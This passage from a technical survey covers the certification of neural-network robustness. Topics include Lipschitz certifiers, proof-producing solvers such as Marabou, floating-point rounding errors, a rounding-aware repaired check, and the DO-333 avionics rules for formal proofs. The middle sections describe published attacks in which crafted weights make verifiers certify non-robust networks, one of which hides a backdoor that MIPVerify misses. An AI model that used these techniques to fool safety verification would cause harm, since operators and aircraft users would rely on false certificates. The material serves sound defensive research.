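- **The match with the deployed network.** The theorem assumes that the scores come from the same network as the constants. If engineers retrain the network and keep the old table of constants, or load the layers incorrectly, the theorem does not apply.
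- **Real arithmetic.** The certifier's own calculation is exact, but its model of the network also uses exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. Murray has found false certificates that arise from this difference.

Murray's faster certifier leaves more to trust in one respect, because the program is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. He proved only its theory in the theorem prover Rocq. In tests on the three image networks, the program's real-arithmetic part exactly reproduced the Dafny certifier's outputs. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop both the proofs and the program. Their use matters less for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step and a person only has to review the definitions, assumptions and final statements. Rocq doesn't check the Python, so errors like those in the earlier certifier are still possible.

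### Solvers that output proofs

A Lipschitz certifier is small enough to verify directly. A complete solver such as Marabou is much larger, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes verifying one as close to infeasible. Solvers also use floating-point arithmetic for speed, which can lead to wrong answers. The alternative is to have the solver output a proof with each answer, and to verify only the much smaller program that checks the proof.

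If the solver finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running the network. If it reports that none exists, the proof has to cover every input in the region. The toy network shows what such a proof contains. At $(0.6, 0.5)$, with a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, separate intervals for the hidden units could not prove robustness. A solver instead looks for an input in the ball where the margin $m = 2h_1 - 4h_2$ is zero or negative. The first unit is always on, so $h_1 = 2p - q$. The second may be on or off, so the solver splits the problem into two cases:

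- If it is on, $h_2 = p + q - 1$. Multiplying the equation for $h_1$ by 2 and the equation for $h_2$ by −4, then adding them, gives $m = 4 - 6q$. Since $q$ is at most 0.6, $m$ is at least 0.4.
- If it is off, $h_2 = 0$. Multiplying the equation for $h_1$ by 2 gives $m = 4p - 2q$, which is at least 0.8.

Neither case allows a margin of zero or below, so the network is robust at this radius. The proof consists of the split and the multipliers. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A program can check them using only multiplication and addition, although finding them requires an optimisation solver. For a larger network, the splits form a tree with a list of multipliers at each leaf.

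*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the first version of Marabou that outputs such proofs. The researchers tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, checking four properties of each. In 113 of the 180 cases, Marabou reported that no violation existed. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of these leaves, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. A more precise solver, cvc5, confirmed Marabou's result for all 77, in under 20 seconds each. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the original problems. But the proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search, so the checker could not detect an error there.

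This first checker was an unverified C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that computes with exact numbers. They proved that the new checker applies Farkas' lemma correctly, that each split covers both cases of a ReLU, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds on ReLUs are valid. They left the full theorem, that no violation exists whenever the checker accepts a proof, for future work.

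The verified parts and exact arithmetic made checking much slower. On 90 problems from a robot-navigation network, the Imandra checker averaged about 106 seconds per proof, roughly 2,000 times the C++ program's 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

Proof size is a more basic problem. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), it depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove intermediate results that the final argument does not use. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the solver's running time.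 No method can make every proof short unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

More recent work aims to make the checker independent of any one solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines a proof format in exact fractions, with small checkers that do not rely on the solver being correct. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check such a certificate grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. That bound applies to each certificate, so a proof with millions of leaves still needs millions of checks.

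The Lipschitz check is much more practical for a stream of camera images because it needs no new proof for each image. A solver is better suited to a fixed list of properties that engineers can prove before deployment, as with ACAS Xu, and it can prove properties that a margin check cannot express. Engineers would want to use the solver's result in a proof about the whole system, such as an aircraft and its controller. Vehicle, a tool that connects network solvers to theorem provers, supports such proofs, but *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still lists importing the solver's own proof as future work. Until that is possible, proofs about the whole system have to assume that the solver's answer is correct.

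## Rounding in the deployed network

The Dafny certifier's theorem covers a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. They usually store a network's values in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Float64 keeps 53 binary digits and float16 keeps 11. In float32, rounding changes the result of an operation by at most about one part in 17 million, unless the result is extremely close to zero or too large for the format.

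This relative error can still be a large absolute error. Float32 numbers just above 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, but near 100 million they are 8 apart. If a program computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right, the addition rounds back to 100,000,000 and the result is 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, the result is 1. The order of operations can change the result, and each unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products.

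### Why the rounded network is not Lipschitz

The expression $(x + 1) - 1$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, it gives 0 at $x = 2^{-24}$. At the next float32 number, which is only $2^{-47}$ further on, it gives $2^{-23}$. The output has moved about 17 million times as far as the input. It jumps by a fixed amount at the point where rounding switches from down to up, however close together the two inputs are. (A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so strictly speaking some constant exists, but one large enough to cover these jumps would be useless for certification.)

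In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard plotted such jumps in an image classifier. When they changed one pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated erratically. No ReLU switched on or off, so rounding was the only possible cause. Rounding can break other properties a proof might rely on. The SoftSign activation, $x/(1 + |x|)$, never decreases as $x$ increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its float32 version sometimes decreases.

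### Attacks on solver-based proofs

A complete verifier can prove robustness right up to the true limit, which leaves no allowance for rounding error. Jia and Rinard exploited this in MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer optimisation. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. The solver could then find an input in the perturbation ball with a margin of almost zero. They made tiny random changes to that input within the ball until rounding error caused the network to assign it to a different class.

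They tried the attack on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five implementations of convolution from the PyTorch library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. All five implementations compute the same formula with the same weights, but the number of successes ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64. The Winograd method, which is faster than the others but rounds more, was the most vulnerable.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving robustness at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, because nobody has proved a limit on the solver's error, and an attacker who chooses the weights can make it larger. They also attacked CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose looser bounds leave some slack. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust and none of the darkened ones, so its slack protected it there. They then built a network with a hidden unit that stays barely off throughout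 the ball in exact arithmetic. CROWN declared this network robust, but they found adversarial inputs for all five implementations.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around the sum $\omega - \omega + 1$, where $\omega$ is at least $2^{54}$. The network adds the terms in an order that gives 1, but a solver that adds them in a different order can get 0 and miss one of the two classes. MIPVerify wrongly declared the network robust in every test, with three solvers. Weights this large look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight can be as small as 2, and the attack still nearly always worked.

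They also used this network to add a backdoor to an MNIST classifier. The trigger is a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, which never occurs in MNIST, and MIPVerify missed the backdoor completely. A very small random change to the weights defends against this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

Murray describes a later attack triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of addition or the precision. A unit that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is on under one order and off under another. A network containing such a unit could pass every test on the developers' computer and fail on the aircraft's. Even a correct proof in exact arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

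Rounding in the certifier's calculation is a separate problem. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had made slightly too large, with success rates of up to 15% for a neural network. It recommends interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) computes Lipschitz constants this way, and the Dafny certifier avoids the problem by using exact fractions. These methods make the constant trustworthy, but they do not account for rounding in the network.

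### Counterexamples to the verified certifier

Murray used the Dafny certifier and its three image networks to test whether the slack in a Lipschitz bound is large enough to cover the networks' rounding errors. He looked for pairs of inputs that a float32 network classifies differently even though one lies within the radius certified for the other.

Murray's search starts from a test image, crosses the decision boundary and then closes in on it from both sides. It found counterexamples for all three networks, and he stopped after collecting 30 for each. The radii were between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. In float16 they were between about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ and $9 \times 10^{-3}$, and in float64 they were at most $5 \times 10^{-15}$. He confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic.

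The slack therefore does not make the certificates sound for the deployed network. But a certificate at a radius of $10^{-6}$ has no practical use, since changing one pixel of an 8-bit image by one grey level already moves the image by about 0.004. Murray also searched at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, starting from certified test images and considering only 8-bit images, and found no counterexamples. This search can miss some, but few or none are likely to exist, because the rounding errors in these networks are tiny (although the certifier never checks this) and most images pass the margin check easily.

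### Large biases that cancel

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. The toy network, for example, has hidden units $h_1 = \max(0, 2p - q)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, p + q - 1)$, and its scores are $h_1 - h_2$ for class A and $3h_2 - h_1$ for class B. Suppose the attacker adds 1,000,000 to the bias of each hidden unit and subtracts 2,000,000 from the score for B. The added amounts then cancel in both scores. In exact arithmetic, the network is still robust at $(0.6, 0.5)$ for every Euclidean radius below 0.167.

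Near a million, float32 numbers are 1/16 apart. At the input $(0.5625, 0.66)$, which is 0.164 away, the original hidden values are 0.465 and 0.2225. Adding a million to each and rounding leaves 0.4375 and 0.25 above the million. The exact network scores A at 0.2425 and B at 0.2025, so it chooses A, but the float32 network scores them at 0.1875 and 0.25 and chooses B.

Murray did the same to the three image networks. He added between one and four million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. For MNIST, this increased the difference between the float32 and exact outputs by about six orders of magnitude, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constants, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images.

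| Network | Radius | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

Each refuted certificate belongs to an ordinary test image, and the adversarial example is also an 8-bit image. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss adversarial examples. The Dafny definition of a network has no biases, so its theorem does not strictly cover the altered networks. The same Lipschitz constants are still valid for them in exact arithmetic. A larger Lipschitz constant would not fix the problem in general, because the size of the jumps does not depend on the distance between the inputs.

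### The repaired check

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let $m_i$ be the exact margin over a competing class $i$, and $\hat m_i$ the margin that the floating-point network produces. Suppose these differ by at most $E_{\text{centre}}$ at the input $v$, and by at most $E_{\text{ball}}$ at every input in the ball around it. Then for every floating-point input $u$ in the ball,

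$$\begin{aligned}
\hat m_i(u) &\ge m_i(u) - E_{\text{ball}} \\
&\ge m_i(v) - L_{i,j}\,\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} \\
&\ge \hat m_i(v) - E_{\text{centre}} - L_{i,j}\,\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Only the middle step uses the Lipschitz constant, because it applies only to the exact network. The argument has to switch from floating-point to exact arithmetic at $u$ and back again at $v$, and it subtracts a rounding allowance each time. The certifier therefore issues a certificate only if, for every competing class,

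$$\hat m_i(v) - L_{i,j}\,\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

To compute the allowances, the certifier works through the network and tracks two numbers. The exact values leaving layer $\ell$ form a vector of length at most $r_\ell$, and the floating-point values are within distance $D_\ell$ of them. At the input, $r_0 = \|v\|_2 + \varepsilon$ and $D_0 = 0$, because the input is already a floating-point vector. For each ReLU layer,

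$$\begin{aligned}
r_\ell &= \|W_\ell\|_2\, r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|_2, \\
D_\ell &= \big(\|W_\ell\|_2 + \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|_2\big) D_{\ell-1} + \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|_2\, r_{\ell-1} + \mu\,\|b_\ell\|_2,
\end{aligned}$$

plus a minute term for results very close to zero. Here $\mu$ is the largest relative rounding error, which is $2^{-24}$ in float32, and $\kappa = (1 + \mu)^{n+1} - 1$ for a layer with $n$ inputs, or roughly $(n + 1)\mu$. The matrix $|W_\ell|$ is $W_\ell$ without its minus signs. It appears because rounding errors depend on the size of each product, so two large products that cancel still leave their errors behind.

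The part of $D_\ell$ proportional to $D_{\ell-1}$ is the error from earlier layers, which layer $\ell$ can stretch like any other difference in its input. The rest is new rounding error. A similar calculation for the last layer's scores gives $E_{\text{ball}}$, and repeating the whole calculation with $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $E_{\text{centre}}$.

These formulas hold only if no value overflows, or exceeds the largest number in the format, which is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in float32 but only 65,504 in float16. The values entering a layer have length at most $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$, so the certifier can rule out overflow in that layer before computing the layer's rounding error. If it cannot rule out overflow, it does not issue a certificate.

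For the toy network with the large biases, we can work out by hand that rounding changes the margin by at most about 0.375 near $(0.6, 0.5)$. The float32 margin at that input is 0.8125 and the Lipschitz constant is 6, so subtracting this allowance twice gives the check $0.8125 - 6\varepsilon - 0.75 > 0$. This certifies only radii below about 0.01, which excludes the counterexample at 0.164. Murray's general formulas give allowances of about 1.6 each, so his certifier would certify nothing here.

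His certifier also rejects every counterexample he found for the image networks. It certifies nothing on the three altered networks at the standard radii.

### The cost in certificates

The repaired check is stricter than the original, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this reduction on the three image networks and three others. HIGGS is a physics task with 28 measurements per example, and EMNIST extends MNIST to letters. The table gives verified robust accuracy.

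| Network | Radius | Exact-arithmetic check | Float32 check | Float32 check with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

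MNIST loses only 0.23 points of verified robust accuracy, but CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its verified robust accuracy. The difference comes mainly from the length of the input compared with the radius, because rounding errors grow with the values in the network, while the Lipschitz term grows with $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, $r_0$ is about 29, or 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. On average, the two rounding allowances together are slightly larger than the Lipschitz term for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses less than a point.

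Width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the hidden layers of a HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 units, the share of inputs that lost their certificates rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

The last column of the table uses measurements to reduce the allowances. The formulas assume worst-case rounding at every layer, so they usually overestimate the error by a lot. Before deployment, engineers can run the network on an input in both float64 and float32 and compare the values in the last hidden layer. The difference, plus a very small bound on the float64 error, bounds the float32 error for that input.

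The certifier bounds the length of each layer's values across the ball by measuring it at the centre and adding the most it could grow within the ball, since it cannot measure every input. This replaces $r_\ell$ with a smaller bound that is still valid. For CIFAR-10, measuring only the error at the centre raises verified robust accuracy from 16.96% to 25.57%, and also using the measured lengths raises it to 27.52%.

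The check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input without measurements and 5 to 16 with them. The computer could also take the measurements in service, but it would then have to run the network in float64 for every input. If it can do that, deploying the float64 network may be simpler. At float64, the repaired check certifies the same inputs as the exact-arithmetic check on every network that Murray tested.

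The results are much worse in float16, where the certifier certifies nothing on any of the networks, with or without measurements. It rejects the CIFAR-10 network because the first layer has 3,072 inputs and $3072 \times 2^{-11} = 1.5$. Once this product reaches 1, the bounds are still sound but too large to be useful. Float16 networks may still be robust, but these bounds cannot prove it. Some accelerators reduce the error by multiplying in float16 and adding the products in float32. Murray leaves modelling them to future work.

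### Comparison with ERAN

Other verifiers also account for rounding in the network. Some researchers translate the network into C code and apply general software verifiers, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes earlier results as mixed. Murray notes that that paper's benchmark only goes up to 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solve few of its problems. As far as he knows, ERAN is the only public verifier that handles both rounding and networks of the size he tested.

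ERAN's GPUPoly method uses bound propagation. It gives each unit lower and upper bounds that are linear in the previous layer's values, then substitutes backwards to the input. The table compares the two methods' verified robust accuracy. Murray's float32 figures include measurements.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 (modified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
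| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly is more precise than Murray's method in exact arithmetic but loses nearly all of its certificates in float32. Murray attributes this to how the two methods account for rounding. His method adds a single allowance to the margin, while GPUPoly widens its bounds at every multiplication, and the widening compounds through the layers.

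The two methods certify different regions. ERAN works in the maximum norm, so Murray divided each Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of inputs. The resulting box fits inside the Euclidean ball, so it is easier to certify.

GPUPoly's own float32 setting does the analysis in float32 as well, and it verifies 90.46% on MNIST but at most 0.02% on the other four networks. Murray also modified GPUPoly to keep the analysis in float64 and account for float32 rounding only in multiplications. This ignores some of the rounding in additions and in the input, so the modified version is not a sound float32 verifier, and its figures are probably too high.

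These differences favour ERAN, but the choice of networks probably favours Murray. All five networks were trained to have small global Lipschitz bounds, which his method relies on. Networks trained for bound propagation might give a very different result, so the comparison does not show that Lipschitz methods handle rounding better in general.

Murray's certifier with measurements was also 11 to 26 times faster than ERAN, even though it ran on a laptop processor and ERAN ran on a data-centre GPU. These figures include the time to compute the norms, spread over the test set.

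### What the check assumes about the hardware

Rocq has verified the theory behind the repaired check, but the Python certifier remains unverified. The theory also assumes that each operation in the deployed network rounds to the nearest floating-point number and that the activation function does not round at all. The second assumption holds for ReLU and the absolute value, but not for tanh or the sigmoid.

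The error bound for a sum of products holds for any order of addition, which covers much of the variation between computers. The Rocq proof covers only one order, so the claim for other orders relies on a standard textbook result. The bound does not cover every way of computing a layer. Winograd convolution, for example, transforms the numbers before multiplying them, so it needs its own error analysis.

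Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, breaks the assumptions by replacing float32 results very close to zero with exactly zero. He therefore ran his networks with a simpler program and tested that it rounded as the theory requires. He also worked out larger error terms that cover TensorFlow's behaviour, although they have not been checked in Rocq. Their effect in float32 is negligible, because they concern numbers below about $10^{-38}$.

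GPUs are harder to cover. *TAO* (2025) reports that results can vary because the system schedules additions differently or merges several operations into one. Software can force identical results, but it is slower and takes considerable engineering effort. *TAO* instead accepts any result within a calculated tolerance, based partly on measured errors. That may be enough to check whether a remote computer ran the right network, but a robustness certificate needs a proven bound.

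Jia and Rinard recommend documenting which implementations each verifier's results cover. For an aircraft, this would mean specifying the processor, the library and the compiler settings, and showing that the executable follows the arithmetic assumed in the verification. DO-333 has a related requirement, called property preservation, for the step from source code to executable.

Jia and Rinard also discuss the option of quantising the network, which restricts its weights and values to a coarse grid so that the computer can add them exactly. With 8-bit integers, for example, the sum of 3,072 products is at most about 50 million in size, which fits in a 32-bit integer, so the order of addition makes no difference. But the network still rounds when it scales the sums back to 8 bits for the next layer, so a proof must cover that step too. When they wrote, researchers had done much less work on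 training and verifying quantised networks than on real-valued ones.

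## What DO-333 requires of a proof

DO-333 lets a developer, under certain conditions, replace some of the reviews, analyses and tests in DO-178C with proofs. Under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, formal methods were only a possible "alternative method". Joyce (2011) notes in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that each applicant had to convince the certification authority that a proof deserved credit. DO-333 sets the conditions in advance. They apply only to proofs that a developer submits as evidence, so a team that uses a prover just to find bugs can ignore them.

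RTCA charges for DO-333, so most public accounts of it come from people who helped write it. Brown and colleagues described the draft in 2010, Joyce the proposed text in 2011, and Moy and Ledinot the published version in 2013. The three accounts agree on nearly everything, but the wording of one objective changed between versions.

A small function is enough to show what the conditions involve. Suppose the following C code limits the command to an aircraft's elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down:

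```c
float limit(float c) {
    if (c < -20) return -20;
    if (c > 20) return 20;
    return c;
}
```

Its low-level requirement, in English, is that the function shall limit the command to between −20 and 20 degrees.

### A formal model and a sound analysis

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is formal if its notation has an unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax (which expressions it allows) and semantics (what each expression means). Requirements, designs and source code can all be formal models. According to Brown and colleagues, the executable can be one too if the analysis gives each instruction the same meaning as the aircraft's processor does.

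The English requirement is not a formal model. It leaves open whether a command of 30 should become 20 or whether the function should reject it. A formal version specifies the result $r$ for each command $c$:

$$r = \begin{cases} -20 & \text{if } c < -20 \\ c & \text{if } -20 \le c \le 20 \\ 20 & \text{if } c > 20 \end{cases}$$

A statement like this, which fixes what a function must return for the inputs it accepts, is called a contract.

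An analysis counts as formal only if it is sound. DO-333 covers three classes of analysis.

**Deductive methods** prove the property by logical argument, usually with the help of a theorem prover. The limiter has three paths. If $c$ is below −20, the function returns −20. If $c$ is above 20, it returns 20. If both comparisons fail, $c$ lies between −20 and 20 and the function returns it unchanged. Each path satisfies the contract. Finding such a proof for a larger program can be difficult or impossible, but Brown and colleagues note that checking a finished one is usually trivial.

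**Model checking** explores every possible behaviour of a model and produces a counterexample if the property fails. If the command were a 16-bit integer, the limiter would have 65,536 possible inputs, which a model checker could easily check. The method is more useful for software with memory, such as the logic that switches an autopilot between modes, where the effect of pressing a button depends on what happened earlier. If the model has too many states, the checker may never finish.

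**Abstract interpretation** runs the program on an over-approximation of its values, such as the intervals used in the neural network calculations. If $c$ can be anything from −100 to 100, the three paths return −20, 20 and some value between them, so the result lies between −20 and 20. The analysis is automatic, but intervals alone cannot prove that a command of 5 comes out as 5, because they do not record how $r$ depends on $c$.

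### Soundness and assumptions

The developer has to justify the soundness of each method. Joyce, a member of the group that drafted the supplement, says that the logic, the software that implements it, any axioms the user adds, and the assumptions about the subject must all be sound. He also worried that nobody had settled what evidence of soundness an applicant should give the authority. A published theorem may not be enough, since the original lemma behind LipSDP was false for one of its variants.

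The developer must also describe and justify every assumption. The deductive proof above assumes that $c$ is a number, which is easy to miss. The proof relies on the fact that a real number neither below −20 nor above 20 must lie between them, but a floating-point variable can also hold the special value NaN ("not a number"), which results from calculations such as 0/0. Both $c < -20$ and $c > 20$ are false for NaN, so the function returns NaN as the elevator command. The developer therefore has to show that no other part of the program ever passes NaN to the limiter.

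One tool can check the assumptions behind another's proofs. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how Airbus does this. Airbus engineers prove contracts with Frama-C, a toolset for C programs, and the proofs assume that arithmetic never overflows. Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation, checks that assumption. Another tool, Fluctuat, bounds the rounding errors to show that they are small enough for Frama-C to treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Murray's rounding allowance serves a similar purpose for neural networks.

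### A conservative rendering of the requirement

If developers translate an English requirement into a formal one, they must show by review or analysis that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the original. Joyce explains that "conservative" means whatever is true of the representation must also be true of what it represents. A conservative model may be pessimistic, but it cannot lead to a false conclusion.

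His example is a system that controls electrical power using three inputs, x, y and z. Input x turns the power on, y can also turn it on, and z turns it off. If an engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y, the power in the model stays off after z until the next x, which is false of the real system. A conservative model without y would have to allow the power to come on at any time. The engineer could then no longer prove that the power stays off, but could still prove that it stays on after x until the next z, which is true of the real system.

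For the limiter, the simple formal requirement $-20 \le r \le 20$ is not conservative, because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it but would leave the pilot without pitch control. The three-case contract rules out that function. No prover can compare a formula with an English sentence, so people must judge whether a formal requirement is conservative, and Brown and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult when the formula and the sentence are far apart. Joyce adds that engineers often use deliberately non-conservative models because such models are good at finding bugs. Under DO-333, these models can't support a claim that a property holds.

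### Tool qualification

A prover with a bug could accept a false proof, so developers must assess each tool and qualify it where necessary, following guidance in DO-330, a companion document also from 2011. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe how Airbus qualified three tools under DO-178B, including Caveat, its prover for C programs. Engineers ran each tool on a set of representative cases and checked that it gave the expected answers. Qualification does not usually involve proving the tool correct, so trust in the proofs rests partly on ordinary testing of the prover, which could miss a bug that appears only in unusual cases.

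A tool's qualification also applies only to a stated context, such as particular options, a processor and an operating system. Brahmi and colleagues report that the number of combinations became very hard to manage. Their newer process automatically checks whether a tool is already qualified for the machine and options in use, and runs the qualification tests if it is not.

Formal-methods tools had rarely gone through qualification when NASA commissioned two studies of the problem, which ran from 2014 to 2016. Kestrel Technology led the second. In the first, NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins carried out a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. It also investigated having the model checker output a proof, so that developers qualify only the program that checks the proof. Researchers have since taken the same approach with Marabou.

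### Why structural coverage does not apply

Three tests of the limiter, with commands of −30, 0 and 30, give full structural coverage because they exercise every line and both outcomes of each comparison. The function is simple enough that they also meet the strictest coverage criterion, which applies at Level A and requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

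Full coverage does not mean the function is correct. If the programmer had typed 25 instead of 20 in the second comparison, all three tests would still pass, but the function would return 22 for a command of 22. A proof attempt would fail and reveal the mistake.

A proof does not run the code, so structural coverage cannot be measured. But measuring coverage can also reveal a missing requirement or code that should not be there, and proving that the code meets a requirement does not reveal these problems. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four other objectives.

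For **complete coverage of each requirement**, developers must show that they have proved every requirement and verified every assumption behind the proofs. A proof covers all inputs at once, so the main risk lies in the assumptions. For the limiter, that risk lies in the contract and the evidence that $c$ is never NaN.

**Completeness of the set of requirements.** The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. Moy and Ledinot explain that, for the first part, it is enough to check that the cases in a contract do not overlap and that together they cover every input. The limiter's three cases cover every real number but not NaN. If the developers cannot guarantee that NaN never arrives, they need a fourth case. Suppose they decide, with the engineers responsible for the whole system, that the function should then return 0. They add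 this to the contract and put a new line at the start of the function:

```c
    if (c != c) return 0;
```

NaN is the only floating-point value that is not equal to itself, so the line affects nothing else.

This check finds gaps in the written requirements. If nobody wrote down a speed limit for the elevator, the check cannot show that one is missing, and Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. In the draft that Brown and colleagues described, developers who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage.

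**No unintended dataflow.** Developers must show that the code's outputs depend only on the inputs that the design allows. Suppose the limiter also stored each command in a shared variable that another function reads. The returned value would still satisfy the contract, but the limiter would have an effect not covered by any requirement. A dataflow analysis lists what each function reads and writes, and comparing the list with the design would reveal the extra variable.

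**No extraneous code.** According to Moy and Ledinot, the published text of this objective concerns extraneous code, meaning any code that developers cannot trace to a requirement, which includes dead code. The draft called the objective the detection of dead and deactivated code. Dead code is code included by mistake that can never run, such as a line left after the limiter's final `return`. Deactivated code is deliberately included but switched off, such as a branch with wider limits for another aircraft model.

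A proof does not help detect dead code, because code that never runs cannot violate a contract. For dead code, DO-333 calls for review or for analysis "other than formal". According to Moy and Ledinot, this is because no algorithm can identify exactly which code is unreachable in every program, so a tool must either raise false alarms or miss some unreachable code. They argue that a tool with few enough false alarms to be practical would miss some, which makes it unsound and therefore unacceptable.

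Joyce worried about this part of the supplement because formal methods were not commonly used to find unintended functions, and developers who could not meet these objectives might have to do almost as much testing as before. The drafting group had also concluded that it was practical to establish coverage of a software component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture of both. In the Airbus process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, engineers either prove a function or test it to the usual coverage criterion, and a configuration file records which they did.

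### From source code to executable

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the executable compiled from it. If a compiler bug reversed one of the limiter's comparisons, the proof would still be valid for the source code, but the elevator command would be wrong. DO-333 therefore adds an objective called property preservation, which requires developers to show that what they proved about the source code is also true of the executable.

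This can fail even if the compiler has no bugs. The widely used compiler GCC has an option, `-ffinite-math-only`, that lets it assume that NaN never occurs. With this option, GCC can remove the limiter's new line as unnecessary. The executable may then not handle NaN as the contract requires, even though the source code does.

There are several ways to provide the evidence:

- Developers can restrict the programming language and the compiler options so that they can trace each piece of executable code back to the source. Moy and Ledinot describe this approach. They note that qualifying the compiler itself is rare because it takes so much effort.
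- They can use a compiler that comes with a proof. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves like the source code. Brahmi and colleagues reported in 2018 that Airbus was moving it into operational projects, where it removes the need for the source-to-executable tracing that Level A usually requires.
- They can check each compilation separately. Souyris and colleagues describe translation validation, in which a separate program proves that one particular executable is equivalent to its source.
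- They can run the contracts as tests. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, proposes this for SPARK, a version of the Ada language with a built-in prover. During integration tests, the program checks each returned value against the contract. If the compiler had reversed a comparison in the limiter, a test with a command of 30 would fail. Developers then repeat the tests without the checks and confirm that the outputs are the same.

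The last option gives high confidence but no proof, because the tests may not reach the code that the compiler got wrong. Moy argued that no reasonable approach could show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in all cases. CompCert is a strong counterexample for C, but it does not help a project written in Ada.

### Why testing remains

Even a perfect compiler would not remove the need for tests. Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would always be mandatory and would be the primary means of verifying the executable. Joyce also described some testing as always necessary, however much a project proves. This is compatible with replacing all of a function's unit tests with a proof, since developers still have to run the integrated software on its hardware.

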